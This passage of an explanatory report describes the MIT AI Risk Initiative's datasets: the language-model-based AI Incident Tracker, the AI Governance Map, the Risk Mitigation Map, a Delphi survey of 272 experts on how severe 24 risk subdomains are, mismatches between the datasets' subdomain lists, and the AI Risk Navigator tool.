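The team built the other datasets to cover what a list of published risks can't, such as which harms have already happened and which risks existing laws address. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also lists two newer projects, a review of how organisations respond to AI risks and a survey on emerging risks in different sectors.

#### Incidents

The AI Incident Tracker sorts reports of real events by type of risk. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, introduced the tool in April 2025 while a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It sends the reports on each incident to Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models, in two stages:

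1. The model summarises the incident, lists the harms, and chooses a domain, a subdomain and the causal labels.
2. The model rates the severity of each harm. It sees only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes.

The severity ratings cover ten kinds of harm, including injury, financial loss and damage to democratic norms. Mylius added them because the Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by type and has no category for deaths or lost money. Spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from the one a human gave.

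The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page. They come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit reports. As TIME explains, journalists cover only some incidents, and not all of those reach the database. In an earlier tally on the Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025, and most of these were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Socioeconomic and environmental harm never exceeded three incidents in a year. This difference probably reflects what people report, since a gradual loss of jobs is harder to record as an incident than a deepfake scam that makes the news.

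In June 2026 the team tested how well language models classify incidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two people labelled ten incidents separately and then agreed on final labels. The team compared these with labels from eight models. For domains and subdomains, most models matched the final labels about as closely as the two people had matched each other. However, with only ten incidents, changing one label moves the score by 10 percentage points. The two people also agreed only weakly on severity, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team plans a larger study and will then reclassify every incident.

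#### Laws and policies

The AI Governance Map shows which risks appear in laws, regulations and standards. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2025), Mylius, Slattery and colleagues piloted it in October 2025 on more than 950 documents from AGORA, an archive run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). By April 2026 the total had passed 1,000, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). A language model rates how well each document covers each subdomain, so one law can count under several. Seven dashboards let users compare documents by features such as sector, legal status and stage of the AI life cycle.

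AI security has the most coverage, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists AI welfare and multi-agent risks among the subdomains with the least. Most of the documents are from the United States, and many are proposals that never became law. The model tends to overstate the coverage of documents that use governance language. Governance failure ranks among the most covered subdomains, but the team warned on an older version of the Initiative's *AI Governance Map* that the model misapplied this category and that the result was unusable.

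#### Mitigations

The AI Risk Mitigation Map lists actions that organisations can take, such as testing a model before release or protecting whistleblowers. Its first version had 831 mitigations from 13 documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* page sorts mitigations into four categories (governance, technical, operational and transparency controls) instead of using the risk taxonomy, so a user can't filter the list for actions that address a particular subdomain of risk.

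### Expert ratings of likelihood and severity

An expert survey published in June 2026 partly makes up for the repository's lack of likelihood and severity ratings. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 subdomains. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about, so the number of severity ratings per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

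For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this once for a future with no new measures against AI risks ("business as usual") and once for a future with practical, cost-effective ones ("pragmatic mitigations"). These were the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

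| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and three of the risks in the table.

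The order within the top five means little, since only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. They differ more in their chance of catastrophe, though the margins of error overlap there too. False information has a high average severity but a much lower chance of catastrophe than dangerous capabilities, so the experts must have expected more of its harm to fall in the middle of the scale.

The percentages are also easy to misread, because a risk can count as catastrophic through financial losses alone. A 12.8% chance of catastrophe from false information, for example, doesn't mean a 12.8% chance that it will kill a million people. The financial threshold is $100 billion, which is much easier to reach than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, but raised it when pilot testing showed that some risks already cause more damage than that each year. They acknowledge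 that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

The experts may have been too pessimistic. Some volunteered for the survey, and volunteers are probably more worried about AI risks than average. Earlier research also found that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues report that their results were broadly within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms, which leaves a lot of room for error.

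The survey gives the repository's users a reasonable starting point for comparing broad types of risk, but they can't use it to rank the 1,725 entries. For example, the subdomain on weapons and cyberattacks covers both national autonomous weapons programmes and individuals misusing ordinary AI tools, so one rating can't describe both. The survey also gives no usable rating for AI welfare, because none of the ten areas of harm included harm to AI systems. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their charts for this reason, although their statements about "all 24 risks" still include it.

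The experts also rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable groups, and information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. They assigned the most responsibility for acting to developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies. The database has no equivalent ratings of vulnerability or responsibility.

### Do the datasets use the same subdomains?

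Most of the datasets use the current 24 subdomains, but one copy of the incident data still uses the original 23.

| Dataset | Contents | Risk subdomains |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Repository | 1,725 entries | 24 |
| AI Incident Tracker | 1,600 incidents | 24 |
| Copy on the AI Incident Database's website | 988 incidents | 23, without multi-agent risks |
| AI Governance Map | Over 1,000 documents | 24 |
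| Expert survey | Ratings from 272 experts | 24 |
| AI Risk Mitigation Map | 831 mitigations (first version) | None |

The mitigation taxonomy's 23 subcategories are unrelated to the original 23 risk subdomains. For example, 3.1 is testing and auditing in the mitigation taxonomy but false or misleading information in the risk taxonomy.

The AI Incident Database uses an older copy of the repository's list of subdomains, which has no multi-agent category. An incident caused by interacting AI systems would have to be filed elsewhere, perhaps under lack of capability or robustness, already the database's largest subdomain with 253 incidents. Someone comparing the two sources would find about 46 published entries on multi-agent risks in the repository and no incidents in the database. They might conclude that these risks are purely theoretical, but the database would show no multi-agent incidents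 even if some had occurred.

Trends in the tracker could have a similar problem, since Mylius's original version also used 23 subdomains. If the team didn't relabel older incidents after adding the 24th, multi-agent incidents would seem to begin when the list changed. The planned reclassification should fix this. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also numbers fraud 4.3 on the tracker's charts, as in the papers, so the incident data doesn't match the numbering on the repository's page either.

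### The AI Risk Navigator

The AI Risk Navigator is a web tool that uses the 24 subdomains to connect the Initiative's datasets. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) announced version 1.0.0 on 21 April 2026. Spencer Michaels built the tool during a fellowship at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, after finding as a user that the datasets had separate web addresses and no easy way to move between them.

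The homepage shows the taxonomy as a grid. Clicking a subdomain opens a page with its definition, a few main findings, and the relevant risks, incidents and governance documents side by side. Users can also browse and filter each dataset separately, for example to find fraud incidents since 2012, or state regulations on bias that are no longer in force. A search box covers all the datasets at once and finds related meanings as well as exact words.

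Users can save any chart as a PNG image and copy a short summary of a subdomain. At launch they couldn't download the underlying data from the Navigator, so anyone who wanted to recalculate a figure had to use the separate datasets. Michaels and colleagues were working on downloads with codebooks (guides to what each column means). They also planned to add three datasets to the existing four, and Michaels was exploring a way to match risks with mitigations.

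Some of this work has probably happened since. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now lists expert assessments among the data that the Navigator connects in its file for AI assistants, but did not list them in the April announcement. In the same file, the Initiative still calls the tool a "research prototype" and warns that it may contain preliminary analyses.

#### Following one subdomain

Michaels and colleagues use false or misleading information (3.1) as their example page. A user researching it could go through the datasets in this order:

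1. **Risks:** The subdomain page gives the definition and shows what the repository has on the subject. The user can open an individual entry for more detail.
2. **Incidents:** The same page shows real events with this label. The AI Incident Database's older copy has 105 of them, making this its fourth-largest subdomain.
3. **Governance documents:** The user can then see which laws and policies address the subject. False information is in neither the five most covered subdomains nor the five least covered.
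4. **Expert ratings:** The survey puts false information fifth for severity under business as usual.

The subdomain is the only link between these records. The Navigator doesn't show that a particular incident is an example of a particular entry, or that a law on the page would have prevented it. Michaels and colleagues call this "co-location rather than synthesis". A user could also miss relevant incidents, because each incident has a single label. If a chatbot gave someone dangerous medical advice, the model might classify the incident under overreliance (5.1) or lack of robustness (7.3) instead of 3.1.

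Researchers can still compare the datasets to find questions to investigate. For example, the experts gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. Two of these, power centralization and environmental harm, are also among the five subdomains that AGORA documents cover least. This could be a serious gap in regulation, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative explains that AGORA collects documents that directly address AI, so it would leave out most general competition and environmental law. A researcher would need to check those laws before concluding that nobody regulates these risks.
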